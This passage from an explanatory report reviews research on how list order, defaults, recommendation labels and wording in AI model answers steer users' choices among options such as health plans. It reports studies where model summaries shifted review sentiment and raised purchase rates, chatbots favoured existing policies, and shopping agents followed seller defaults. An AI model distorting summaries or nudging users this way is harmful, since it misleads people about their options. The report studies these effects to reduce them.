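If we now add a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the score of the plan listed first, Alder wins 62.5% of the time when it is listed first, and Birch wins 87.5% of the time when it is. Averaged over both orders, Birch wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the hidden preference.

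The paper found the same thing in real output. At temperature 0, the models chose colours by position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour, and in one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. Order had therefore been hiding preferences as well as breaking ties. However, the researchers had selected pairs in which neither option consistently won, so these results don't show how often position would override a large difference.

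### Settings and upgrades

The amount of reasoning a model does before choosing can also change how much order affects its choice. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on people. The models looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it did for people. Unlike people, the models were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected the final choice mostly at low reasoning effort, and higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one.

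In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found strong position biases that differed between models and that changing the interface did not easily remove. The models' shopping behaviour also shifted when a provider upgraded its model. A test result may therefore not hold after the next upgrade, even if the prompt and the list of options stay the same.

### Why people sometimes show more order bias than models

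In the two-product shop, people barely responded to order, while several models responded very strongly. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the reverse in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They showed thirteen models 48 song titles in random order and asked each to pick four songs to preview. Most models spread their picks almost evenly across the 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early ones. The human data came from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which website visitors could listen to and download unfamiliar songs. The visitors' picks clustered near the top of the list far more than the models' did. The paper shows this difference in a chart but gives no effect size in points.

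The tasks were very different. In the shop, people had to buy one of the two products in front of them, so they had little to gain by stopping early. At Music Lab, hearing a song took time, and the average visitor sampled fewer than four of the 48. Many probably never considered the songs at the bottom. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that limits on how much people can process explain the difference. A model receives all 48 titles at once, so the last title is as available to it as the first.

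The music task also gave the models each simulated listener's favourite and second-favourite genres, while the shoppers in the main experiment had no stated tastes. Choosing four songs leaves more room for variety than choosing one product, and most of the music models ran with much more randomness than the shopping models. These differences probably helped spread the models' picks, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

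Order affects people most when looking at every option takes effort, and models most when the options are hard to tell apart. Neither study shows whether people or models are more biased in general. The two-product shop is the closer match for a user comparing three plans in one short answer, while Music Lab is a better guide for a user scrolling through a long answer with twenty laptops. A compact table with one line per laptop would make the last one easier to reach.

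### Putting the verdict before the details

Order also matters within the description of a single option. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Everyone read the product description first. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers edited the summaries to produce a positive and a negative version of each.

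Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. According to the paper's regression, a negative summary lowered people's opinion of a product by about 1.5 points when read first and by about 0.6 when read second. A positive summary raised opinions by only about 0.3 points when read first and less than 0.2 when read second. Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further toward the reviews.

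Part of the difference may be reasonable, because someone who has just read four reviews learns very little from a summary that agrees with them, while the reviews still add details for someone who read the summary first. But participants didn't always notice what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more.

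An assistant writing about Cedar can likewise open with "Members are disappointed with Cedar" and then give the facts, or give the facts first. The experiment suggests that a verdict would have more influence if it came first, particularly a negative one. It measured ratings of one product at a time, though, so it doesn't show how many people would switch between plans. If an assistant opens with an overall verdict on one plan, it should do the same for the others.

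### From the source's order to the user's choice

When an assistant searches the web, the order of options in its sources can influence the order in its answer. A comparison site that lists Birch first can therefore affect users who never visit the site. No study cited here measures the full effect of source order on users, but multiplying the effect of source order on the answer by the effect of the answer's order on users gives a rough estimate.

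Suppose Birch heads the assistant's answer 80% of the time when the source lists it first, and 20% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that heading the answer adds 7 points to Birch's share of users' choices, roughly what front placement was worth in the e-book experiment. When the source lists Birch first, Birch gains on average 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 points from heading answers. When the source lists it elsewhere, Birch gains 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points. The source's order is therefore worth:

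(0.8 − 0.2) × 7 = 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points

This calculation assumes that the source's order affects the user only by changing which plan the answer lists first. If the assistant also writes more about the plan it read first, and the extra text adds 2 points, the total is 6.2 points. The calculation also assumes that, across users, a plan's chance of being listed first is uncorrelated with how much being listed first helps it.

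The second assumption could easily fail. Imagine that half of users state no criterion, so the assistant copies the source's order, and that coming first is worth 12 points with these users because they have little else to judge by. The source's order then has an effect of 12 points. The other half state a criterion. For them, the source's order raises Birch's chance of coming first only from 40% to 60%, and coming first is worth 2 points, so the effect is 0.4 points. The averages are the same as before, at a 0.6 change in the chance of coming first and 7 points for doing so, but the true average effect is 6.2 points. Anyone using the formula should calculate it separately for users with and without a stated criterion, then average the results.

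The 80% and 20% can only come from repeated runs, because deployed assistants almost never give the same ordered list twice. In the SparkToro test described earlier, some answers named two or three brands and others ten or more. Search Engine Land reports that certain brands still appeared in 60% to 90% of answers to a given kind of request, though their positions varied widely. One answer that lists Birch first is therefore very weak evidence that the assistant favours Birch.

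Running each source order 50 times still leaves some uncertainty. If the results are exactly 80% and 20%, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.44 to 0.76. Multiplying by 7 gives a steering effect between 3.1 and 5.3 points, not counting any uncertainty about the 7.

### Shuffling the answer in code

The simplest way to break this chain is to have ordinary software set the order. The model writes a separate description of each plan, and the program shuffles the descriptions before displaying them. Each plan then comes first in a third of the answers, regardless of the order in the source, and the 0.6 in the calculation becomes zero.

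Shuffling the options in both the model's input and its output addresses more of the problem than shuffling either one alone. If only the input is shuffled, the model can still put a favoured option first when it writes. Shuffling only the output is also incomplete, since the input order may already have affected what the model wrote about each option. Asking the model to choose a random order is a weaker solution, because the order then comes from the system whose bias is in question. Nor can the variation in deployed assistants' answers replace shuffling, because a list can change on nearly every run while one brand still comes first far more often than the rest.

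If a program shuffles the options, each description has to stand alone, because a sentence such as "Birch costs $80 more" makes no sense to a reader who hasn't read about Alder yet. The program should also keep the same order for the rest of the conversation, or a user who asks about "the second one" may get an answer about the wrong plan.

Even then, as Yin and colleagues point out, randomising only changes which option benefits from the bias. This matters most when one option is better for the user. If the Birch plan suits a patient best, shuffling three plans puts another one first in two answers out of three.

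### Averaging and iterative selection

When the assistant has to rank the plans itself, it can read them in several orders and combine the results. Three plans have only six orders, so trying all of them takes little compute. But if the model always picks the first plan, each plan wins twice and the average is a tie, whichever plan the model would otherwise prefer. Repeating the choices at a higher temperature can reveal the preference, as in the example with scores of 5.0 and 5.1, but it takes many more runs.

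Longer lists have too many possible orders to try them all. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) proposes a method called RISE, for "ranking via iterative selection". The model picks one item, the program removes it from the list, and the process repeats until the list is empty. The model makes one choice at each step instead of producing a complete ranking at once.

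They tested RISE by having Llama 3.3 70B rank the same films from a list and from its reverse. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With ten films, RISE raised the score from 0.67 to 0.75, so the share of pairs that changed order fell from about one in six to one in eight. With thirty films, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.69, and the share fell from more than a quarter to less than a sixth. Combining three shuffled rankings scored 0.66 with ten films and 0.48 with thirty, almost the same as using no correction.

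The method reduced accuracy in one of the two datasets. With lists of ten books from Amazon, the average share of a user's three favourites that reached the top five fell from 78% to 72%. With films, it rose from 72% to 76%.

Averaging did better in a follow-up by the same team, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), which gave three smaller models 25 items in 20 different orders. Agreement between the resulting rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70 with no remedy, 0.72 to 0.80 with three shuffles combined, and 0.76 to 0.83 with iterative selection. Iterative selection took 25 passes through the model for each ranking, while combining shuffles took three.

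The 2026 paper also tested a method that measures a model's position bias in advance and corrects for it. In the case the researchers plotted, the correction gave items in every input position a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five. Yet agreement between rankings of the same items was below 0.13 for every model. A developer who checks only whether each position has an equal chance could therefore approve a system whose rankings change almost completely when the items are reshuffled.

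A perfectly stable ranking has a drawback for neutrality because it gives the same plan the benefit of first place for every user with the same request. Iterative selection is useful when the user has asked for a ranking. If the user has only asked what the plans are, a stable order based on the model's own preferences steers people more consistently than a shuffled one.

### Alphabetical order

Alphabetical order needs no model, and anyone can check it. It suits long lists in which people look up names they already know, such as a directory of doctors. When the options are unfamiliar, though, alphabetical order favors the same one for every user, unlike shuffling. Alder always comes before Birch, so if first place is worth 7 percentage points, Alder gains 7,000 of every 100,000 customers because of its name. Companies can also exploit the rule by choosing names that begin with A. Labeling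 the list "in alphabetical order" tells readers that it isn't a ranking, but Cedar can still lose readers who stop at the first acceptable plan.

### Sorting by what the user asked for

Sorting works best when the user has given a criterion that puts the options in a clear order, such as lowest monthly payment. The tendency to favour the first option (primacy) then helps the user. The assistant should still say how it sorted the options.

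Sorting options by a criterion works badly when they barely differ on it. If Alder cost $310 and Birch $312, Alder would get the full advantage of first place for a difference of $2. The assistant could say "Alder and Birch cost almost the same" and list those two in random order before Cedar. Sorting also works badly when the assistant chooses the criterion. Sorting by price for a user who hasn't mentioned price encourages them to treat it as the main issue, and an operator could pick whichever criterion puts its own plan first.

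Ordering options by popularity is especially risky, because a high position helps make an option popular. Hashemi and colleagues re-analysed the original Music Lab data to see how well the choices of the first 30 visitors predicted everyone else's. The correlation was 0.32 when the site showed download counts but arranged the songs randomly in a grid, and 0.72 when it listed the songs by number of downloads. The correlation between a song's success and its popularity among people who saw no counts fell from 0.74 to 0.56. The change from a grid to a list may explain some of these differences. Even so, ordering by popularity can turn a few early choices into a lasting lead, so an assistant shouldn't do it unless the user wants to know what other people chose.

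If the user has given no criterion, the assistant can ask for one or shuffle the plans in code and say they are "in random order". Once the user replies "I mostly care about keeping my doctor", it should list the plans that include that doctor first.

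## Marking an option as the default or the recommendation

Users may take the first plan in a list as the assistant's favourite, but an assistant can favour a plan much more strongly. It can recommend the plan by calling it "best overall", or make it the default by starting to fill in the application and mentioning that the user may stop it. A user who then does nothing ends up with the plan only if it was the default.

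### Why people stay with defaults

A *default* is the option a person gets if they don't choose. Suppose an employer renews everyone's Alder plan each January unless they pick another. Many employees would probably keep Alder, and researchers offer three explanations. The simplest is effort, since comparing plans and filling in a form takes an evening. Alder may also become a reference point. An employee considering Birch then sees the extra $80 a month as a loss and the smaller deductible as a gain, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Finally, employees may read the default as advice, assuming the employer had a good reason to pick Alder.

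In the best-known experiment, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors and varied the default answer. According to *In the Literature* (2005), a summary from the American Medical Association's ethics journal, 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to answer with no default. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap.

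That gap compares two opposite defaults. Compared with asking the question with no default, making people donors unless they objected raised agreement by only 3 points, which could be chance, while making them non-donors by default lowered it by 37. A default can therefore have a large effect in one direction and almost none in the other. Agreeing to donate is also just one step towards a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review of real donation policies, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate.

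*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no choice. This is the gap between opt-out and opt-in, so it overstates the effect to expect from adding a default to a neutral question. The results varied a lot, with 46 effects clearly positive, ten not statistically significant and two negative.

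Two trained coders rated how strongly each of the three explanations applied to each study's design. Defaults worked better when people were likely to see them as advice or as the existing state of affairs, but ratings of effort did not predict the size of the effect. This matters for chat answers because they can suggest advice or a reference point without preselecting anything. The evidence is rough, since the coders agreed only moderately about advice and effort, and few of the studies made switching hard, so an effect of effort would have been hard to detect. Defaults also affected consumer purchases more than other decisions, which is a reason for caution in product comparisons.

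*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) provides more direct evidence that people read defaults as advice. It reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who played policymakers tended to choose the default that matched their own preferences. When the default was to be a donor, other participants inferred that the policymakers were more likely to be donors themselves and to think others should be. This inference was therefore often correct, which makes it another case where the way someone presents a choice conveys information about their views.

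*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a preregistered experiment with 602 Americans that added a version with no default. Even in that version, participants drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes. They also saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. Users may therefore think an assistant has an opinion even when it doesn't mark any option.

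### Which chat phrases are true defaults

The table sorts some things an assistant might write by what a user gets without replying.

| What the assistant writes | What a silent user gets | How it may influence the choice |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll enrol you in Birch tonight unless you stop me." | Birch | Effort, reference point and implied advice |
| "Your Alder plan renews on 1 January." | Alder | Effort, reference point and implied advice |
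| "You're on Alder now, and it ends in December." | No plan | Reference point |
| "Best overall: Birch" | No plan | Open advice |
| "If unsure, go with Birch." | No plan | Advice that also saves the user from comparing |
| "Most people choose Birch." | No plan | Implied advice from other customers |

Only the enrolment and the renewal are true defaults. The assistant creates the default in the enrolment message, but the renewal would happen even if the assistant didn't mention it. The other phrases can make an option seem like the default, but the user still has to act.

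Some cases are mixed. "I'll work out your yearly costs with Birch, unless you'd rather see Alder or Cedar" sets a default for the calculation but not for the purchase. A user who doesn't object will then know more about Birch than about the other plans. "Shall I go ahead with Birch?" doesn't enrol anyone who stays silent, but it makes Birch the only plan a user can get by typing "yes".

The 27-point average comes from studies of preselected options, so it doesn't apply to a badge or a phrase. For "most people choose Birch", a better starting guess is the 9.9-point effect that added lines had on people in the two-product shop, though shoppers may trust a claim on a seller's page less than users trust one in an assistant's answer.

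### Calling an option the current one

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested whether describing an option as the current one affects people's choices in a chat. About 1,100 people talked to a chatbot, which then gave them a decision with two options. The chatbot described one option, the other, or neither as current. All participants had to reply with a choice, so there was no true default. The researchers adapted the three decisions from a 1988 study of *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer the existing arrangement.

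In one scenario, participants divided a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When neither option was described as the current budget, 23% chose to give 60% to car safety. When that option was described as current, 51% chose it, and when an even split was described as current, 14% did. Calling the 60% option current therefore raised support for it by 28 points compared with the neutral wording, and by 37 points compared with calling the even split current.

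The second scenario offered teaching jobs at a prestigious college on the east coast and a less prestigious one on the west coast. The share of participants who chose the prestigious college was 53% when they already worked at the other one, 55% when both jobs were new offers and 70% when they already worked at the prestigious one. The 17-point difference between 53% and 70% is imprecise because each group had only 50 to 76 people. Its rough 95% interval is about zero to 34 points, compared with 21 to 53 points for the budget scenario.

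The third scenario, a choice between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, showed no significant effect. But as printed, the paper's table shows 74% choosing the moderate-risk investment when it was the current one and 22% when the high-risk one was, which would be the largest effect in the study. The table most likely swaps the two investments in one row. The shares choosing the moderate-risk investment would then be 74% and 78%, which fits the paper's tiny effect size and the 73% who chose it under neutral wording.

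Pilli and Nallur also expected tired people to stick with the current option more often. Half of the participants first had to compare and remember details of several options, such as musicians. They reported much more mental effort than those who answered simple yes-or-no questions, but the status quo effect did not differ significantly between the groups. In the budget scenario, for example, the share rose from 16% to 47%.

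Not all of these effects are mistakes. Someone who already teaches on the east coast may have a home and friends there, and the participants may have imagined this, so the wording changed the facts of the scenario as well as its presentation. A fair test of an assistant would keep the user's situation the same and compare "Alder costs $310" with "Alder, your current plan, costs $310", for a user who has Alder and would lose nothing by leaving it.

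### Accepting a recommendation on less evidence

A recommendation can change how people judge evidence even when it doesn't make them less accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. One group had no AI help. Three groups got the AI's verdict, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The AI was right 70% of the time. A fifth group used a *hypothesis-driven* design, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty without giving a verdict.

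Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a verdict needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion *c* from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two cases apart from how readily they answer "yes":

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person spots, and the false alarm rate is the share of absent themes they report as present. Z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A lower *c* means a person says "yes" on weaker evidence. Compared with having no AI, *c* was 0.19 lower with a verdict alone, 0.34 lower with a verdict and explanation, and 0.21 lower with a verdict and exploration tools.

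Suppose someone spots 70% of real themes and wrongly reports 10% of absent ones. If *c* falls by 0.34 and their ability to tell real themes from absent ones stays the same, they will spot 81% and wrongly report 17%. Their overall accuracy barely changes because the extra false reports nearly offset the extra themes they find.

In the hypothesis-driven group, *c* was 0.09 lower than with no AI, not a statistically significant difference. But the gap between that and the 0.19 for a bare verdict is small given the uncertainty in both figures, so the advantage of leaving out the verdict is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Participants also took longer in the hypothesis-driven group, spending 48.5 seconds on each decision compared with 28.9 with a bare verdict. Those who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at spotting themes but had similar thresholds, although none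 of them were professionals doing their own job.

The experiment gives a reason not to judge a recommendation only by whether users pick the right plan on average, although finding a theme in 16 words is very different from choosing insurance. If "Birch suits you" leads people to check less before agreeing, the people harmed are those for whom Birch is wrong. Adding an explanation may not protect them, since the group with explanations had the lowest threshold.

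### How models respond to defaults

Models also encounter defaults, for example on a web page that preselects a plan. In the basket game described earlier, accepting the default usually helped, because Cherep and colleagues had made the basket with the most prizes the default. GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points to nearly 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. Following defaults elsewhere is dangerous because a seller will not choose them for the buyer's benefit. Neither telling the models to reason step by step nor showing them examples of people playing removed their sensitivity to nudges.

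In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the longer reasoning available in newer models makes them harder to influence. They ran 3,600 shopping agents, built on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated grocery store. Each agent bought one product from each of six categories. Some saw a default, some saw a cue about what other people chose, and some saw neither. Both the default and the cue influenced choices. More reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of cues about other people's choices, mainly in the smaller ones. A developer who increases reasoning to help an assistant resist preselected options could therefore make it more likely to choose a plan labelled "our most popular".

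The reason for a default also seems to affect how models respond to it. In tests for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), researchers told models that the label marking an option as current or default was random and that switching was free. Several of the label's average effects were small, while advice still had large effects. None of the planned tests in this part of the study confirmed an effect, though this doesn't prove that there is none. The pattern fits the implied-advice explanation, because a random label carries no advice.

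### Chatbots that favour existing policies

A model can also favor the status quo in its advice. Chatbots backed a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place but only 34% of the time when it was new, according to *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. The University of Waterloo announced the findings in October 2026 in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*.

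ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that the policy result is based on 28,800 responses from six chatbots. The announcement's totals of 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts cover the whole project. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one dilemma, wind turbines would pause while birds migrated, reducing their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

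ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a chatbot backing a plan were 7.5 times higher when the plan already existed. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", and the raw percentages give a ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between dilemmas. The 36-point difference is easier to interpret. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the preference doesn't seem to be specific to one company's model.

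People also tend to favour the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling lower when it was planned than when it already existed. Models may have learned this preference from human writing, and may exaggerate it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. There can be good reasons to keep a policy, since reversing it may be disruptive, but the answer should include those reasons so that the user can assess them.

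Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the same status quo bias in advice about recipes or home heating. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to users whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative, and having owned an electric car is also good evidence of what the user likes. Nobody acted on the advice, so the study measures the models' recommendations and not their effect on people.

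### Deciding whether to mark an option

An assistant should first check whether one option is already the default, meaning that it takes effect if the user does nothing. If Alder renews automatically, even an answer that favours neither plan should tell the user so. The assistant can do this without recommending Alder by writing "Alder renews on 1 January unless you choose another plan by 15 December", but "You're all set with Alder" would be a recommendation.

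If the assistant has good grounds to recommend a plan, it can mark that plan as recommended. The mark itself should include the criterion and the reason, as in "Birch costs you least if your medical bills will be above $2,460 a year." A label like "Best overall" doesn't show how the assistant weighed price against doctors and deductibles. If the criterion came from the operator, such as a preference for partner insurers, the assistant should say that too.

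Giving a reason for a recommendation makes it easier to check but doesn't necessarily reduce its influence. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* found that people's response to a preselected option depended on why they thought someone had preselected it. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) reports that defaults with a stated reason promoted purchases of green products by making people less resistant. A writer who wants to influence the choice as little as possible should leave the option unmarked rather than add a reason.

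"If unsure, go with Birch" needs a similar repair, because the right advice depends on what the user is unsure about. For someone who can't predict their medical bills, the assistant could write:

> If you can't estimate your bills, you can compare the most you could pay in a year, which is $6,720 with Alder and $6,180 with Birch. But if you need no care, Alder saves you $960.

This replaces a vague instruction with the user's choice between a lower worst-case cost and a lower cost in a healthy year. The assistant can then recommend Birch if the user says a large bill would be hard to pay.

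"Most people choose Birch" is worth including only if the user wants to know and the assistant has a figure for a relevant group, which the answer should name. Most of an insurer's customers may be healthy 25-year-olds, whose choices are little help to someone planning knee surgery. If the phrase came from the insurer's page, the assistant should attribute it to the insurer or drop it.

An agent that can buy things should ask "Alder or Birch?" and wait for an answer before committing the user to a plan. The no-default question in the organ donor experiment also asked people to choose. Asking every time would be tiresome for minor steps that are easy to undo. For example, the agent can sort the plans by monthly price, say so, and let the user change the order.

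### Spotting a default that nobody marked

A quick way to check an answer for a default is to imagine that the user replies "OK". If that would lead to one particular plan, the answer contains a default, whatever its wording. The default often comes from the closing line. After an even comparison, "Want me to start the Birch application?" makes Birch the easiest plan to get. The assistant can avoid this by asking "Would you like to apply for one of these?" instead.

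An answer can also make one plan the reference point by describing the others relative to it. "Birch is $390 a month, Alder is $80 less and Cedar is $80 more" makes Birch look like the normal plan. Giving all three prices removes this effect. Words such as "standard", "stick with", "switch" and "alternatively" can have the same effect. A judge can test such a word by applying it to another plan. If "the standard choice" would be just as true of Cedar, the writer should delete it or say what makes Birch standard. "Your current plan" is true only of the plan the user has, so it can stay if it matters to the decision.

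A default in the model's own judgement is harder to see. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models would argue faithfully for either side of a question on request but leaned towards their own opinions when a user wanted advice on a real decision. Asking an assistant for advice is therefore a better way to find out which plan it favours than asking it to make the case for Alder and then for Birch. A tester can ask once as a user who has Alder and is considering Birch, and again with the plans reversed, keeping the medical needs the same and assuming no cost for switching. If the assistant recommends staying both times, it is treating the current plan as the default.

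## Wording the attributes of each option

Even if an answer treats no plan as the default, it can change what people pick through attribute framing, which means stating either the good or the bad side of a fact. But some of the largest published effects come from texts that did more than reword a fact, so interpreting them requires knowing what each study changed.

### Attribute framing and risky-choice framing

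In 1988, Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth asked people to rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Both labels describe the same meat, but people rated it better when it was labeled "75% lean". The difference shrank when they tasted the beef.

Risky-choice framing is a different effect, because it changes people's willingness to gamble. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% chose it when they were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die.

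Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that each additional life saved or lost makes less of an impression than the one before. They later estimated, from gambles with money, that the impression grows roughly as the amount to the power of 0.88. On that scale, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain programme looks better. Counted as deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and the gamble about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. (This leaves out a further adjustment for how people judge probabilities.)

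An assistant has to watch for risky-choice framing when one option is certain and another is not, as with fixed and variable mortgage rates. Most product comparisons involve only attribute framing, so the 50-point gap in the disease problem is a poor guide to how much wording affects choices in them.

In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues, patients, doctors and business students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. The figures for radiation were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same results stated as deaths. Only 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors about as much as patients.

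Each version described both treatments in the same way, so neither openly favoured one. The 26-point effect probably arose because 10 deaths against none looks like a bigger difference than 90 survivors against 100. Something similar can happen with health plans. If 88 in every 100 doctors accept Alder and 90 accept Birch, Alder has 2% fewer doctors who accept it but 20% more who refuse it (12 against 10). Matching descriptions can therefore still steer people, which is a good reason to give both sides of a rate, such as how many doctors accept a plan and how many refuse it.

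Framing effects also occur in chat. Pilli and Nallur tested three kinds of framing in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), a preregistered study in which 1,648 people made decisions with a chatbot. One problem used risky-choice framing, another gave the distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes, and the third used goal framing, which stresses a reason to act, such as the environmental benefit of public transport. Framing affected people's decisions, and a more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of the biases in the study but not others. A long comparison could therefore make users more susceptible to its wording, although the study did not test product comparisons.

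### Why a favourable description works

In the beef study, "lean" probably made people think of healthy food and "fat" made them think of grease, and these associations influenced how they judged the whole product. As with the half-full cup, people may also have inferred something from the choice of words.

Levin and Gaeth explained the weaker effect after tasting with an averaging model, in which a person's judgement is a weighted average of everything they know about the product. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the label alone leads to a rating of 6 for "75% lean" and 4 for "25% fat", and that the taste alone leads to a 5. If people weigh the taste and the label equally, the ratings become 5.5 and 4.5, and the gap halves.

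If the model is right, wording will most influence users who know little else about the options. A first-time buyer has only the text to go on, while someone whose doctor has accepted Birch for years also has direct experience, much like having tasted a product.

### When a summary changes the sentiment

An assistant often has to summarise what it has read about an option, and the summary may sound better or worse than the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Language models summarised Amazon reviews and news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models. An earlier version of the paper with fewer models, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias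 in Users?* (2025), reported 21.86%.

Some of those differences are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, its labels would differ in up to about 15% of pairs with no real change. The actual error rate should be lower, because GPT-4o-mini will often make the same mistake on a review and its summary, but a gap of one or two percentage points between models is still weak evidence that they differ.

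A change of label isn't always a distortion either. In one example, a review praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage, and ends with the reviewer returning it. The judge called the review neutral and GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary negative, but many readers would call the review negative too, because it ends in a return. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that it had no comparison with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study can't show whether models are better or worse than people at this.

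The purchase experiment tested what happens when the sentiment does change. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original (83.7% and 52.3% in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). Press reports say people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but 32 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

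The researchers chose extreme cases, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The earlier version of the paper breaks down the changes for four models, and only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews changed in this way. If every one of those had the full 31-point effect, the average across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

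The experiment also didn't test wording alone, because a summary that turns a complaint into praise has changed or omitted facts. Participants decided whether to buy one product, so the 31-point effect doesn't measure steering between competing options. The result is best read as a warning about what one badly distorted summary can do. If that summary describes one of three plans, the averages across thousands of reviews don't protect the person choosing from being misled.

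Distortions could also make options look more alike than they are. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan found that AI summaries of hotel reviews raised a measure of positive sentiment by 0.23 on average, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. The increase was also larger for hotels with few reviews. If bad hotels gain more than good ones, a user who reads only the summaries will underestimate the difference between them.

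### Remedies for distorted summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 mitigation methods, some aimed at sentiment and others at uneven coverage or false statements. The simplest was a prompt that told the model it was "an unbiased summarizer" and should preserve the original sentiment. On Amazon reviews, the share of summaries whose label differed from the original review's rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 14.5% to 15.2% for Llama 3 8B. It fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3 Mini, so the average over the three models barely changed. On news interviews, the prompt reduced the share by about one percentage point for each model, which is too little to matter given the judge's errors.

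Another method multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3 as the model wrote. It gave the lowest rate of sentiment changes for Llama 3 8B on Amazon reviews, at 13.6%, but more than doubled the share of summaries that leaned towards the start of the review. It would also be a poor choice for comparing products, because it makes criticism rarer whatever the review contains, so the product that deserves the most criticism would look better than it should.

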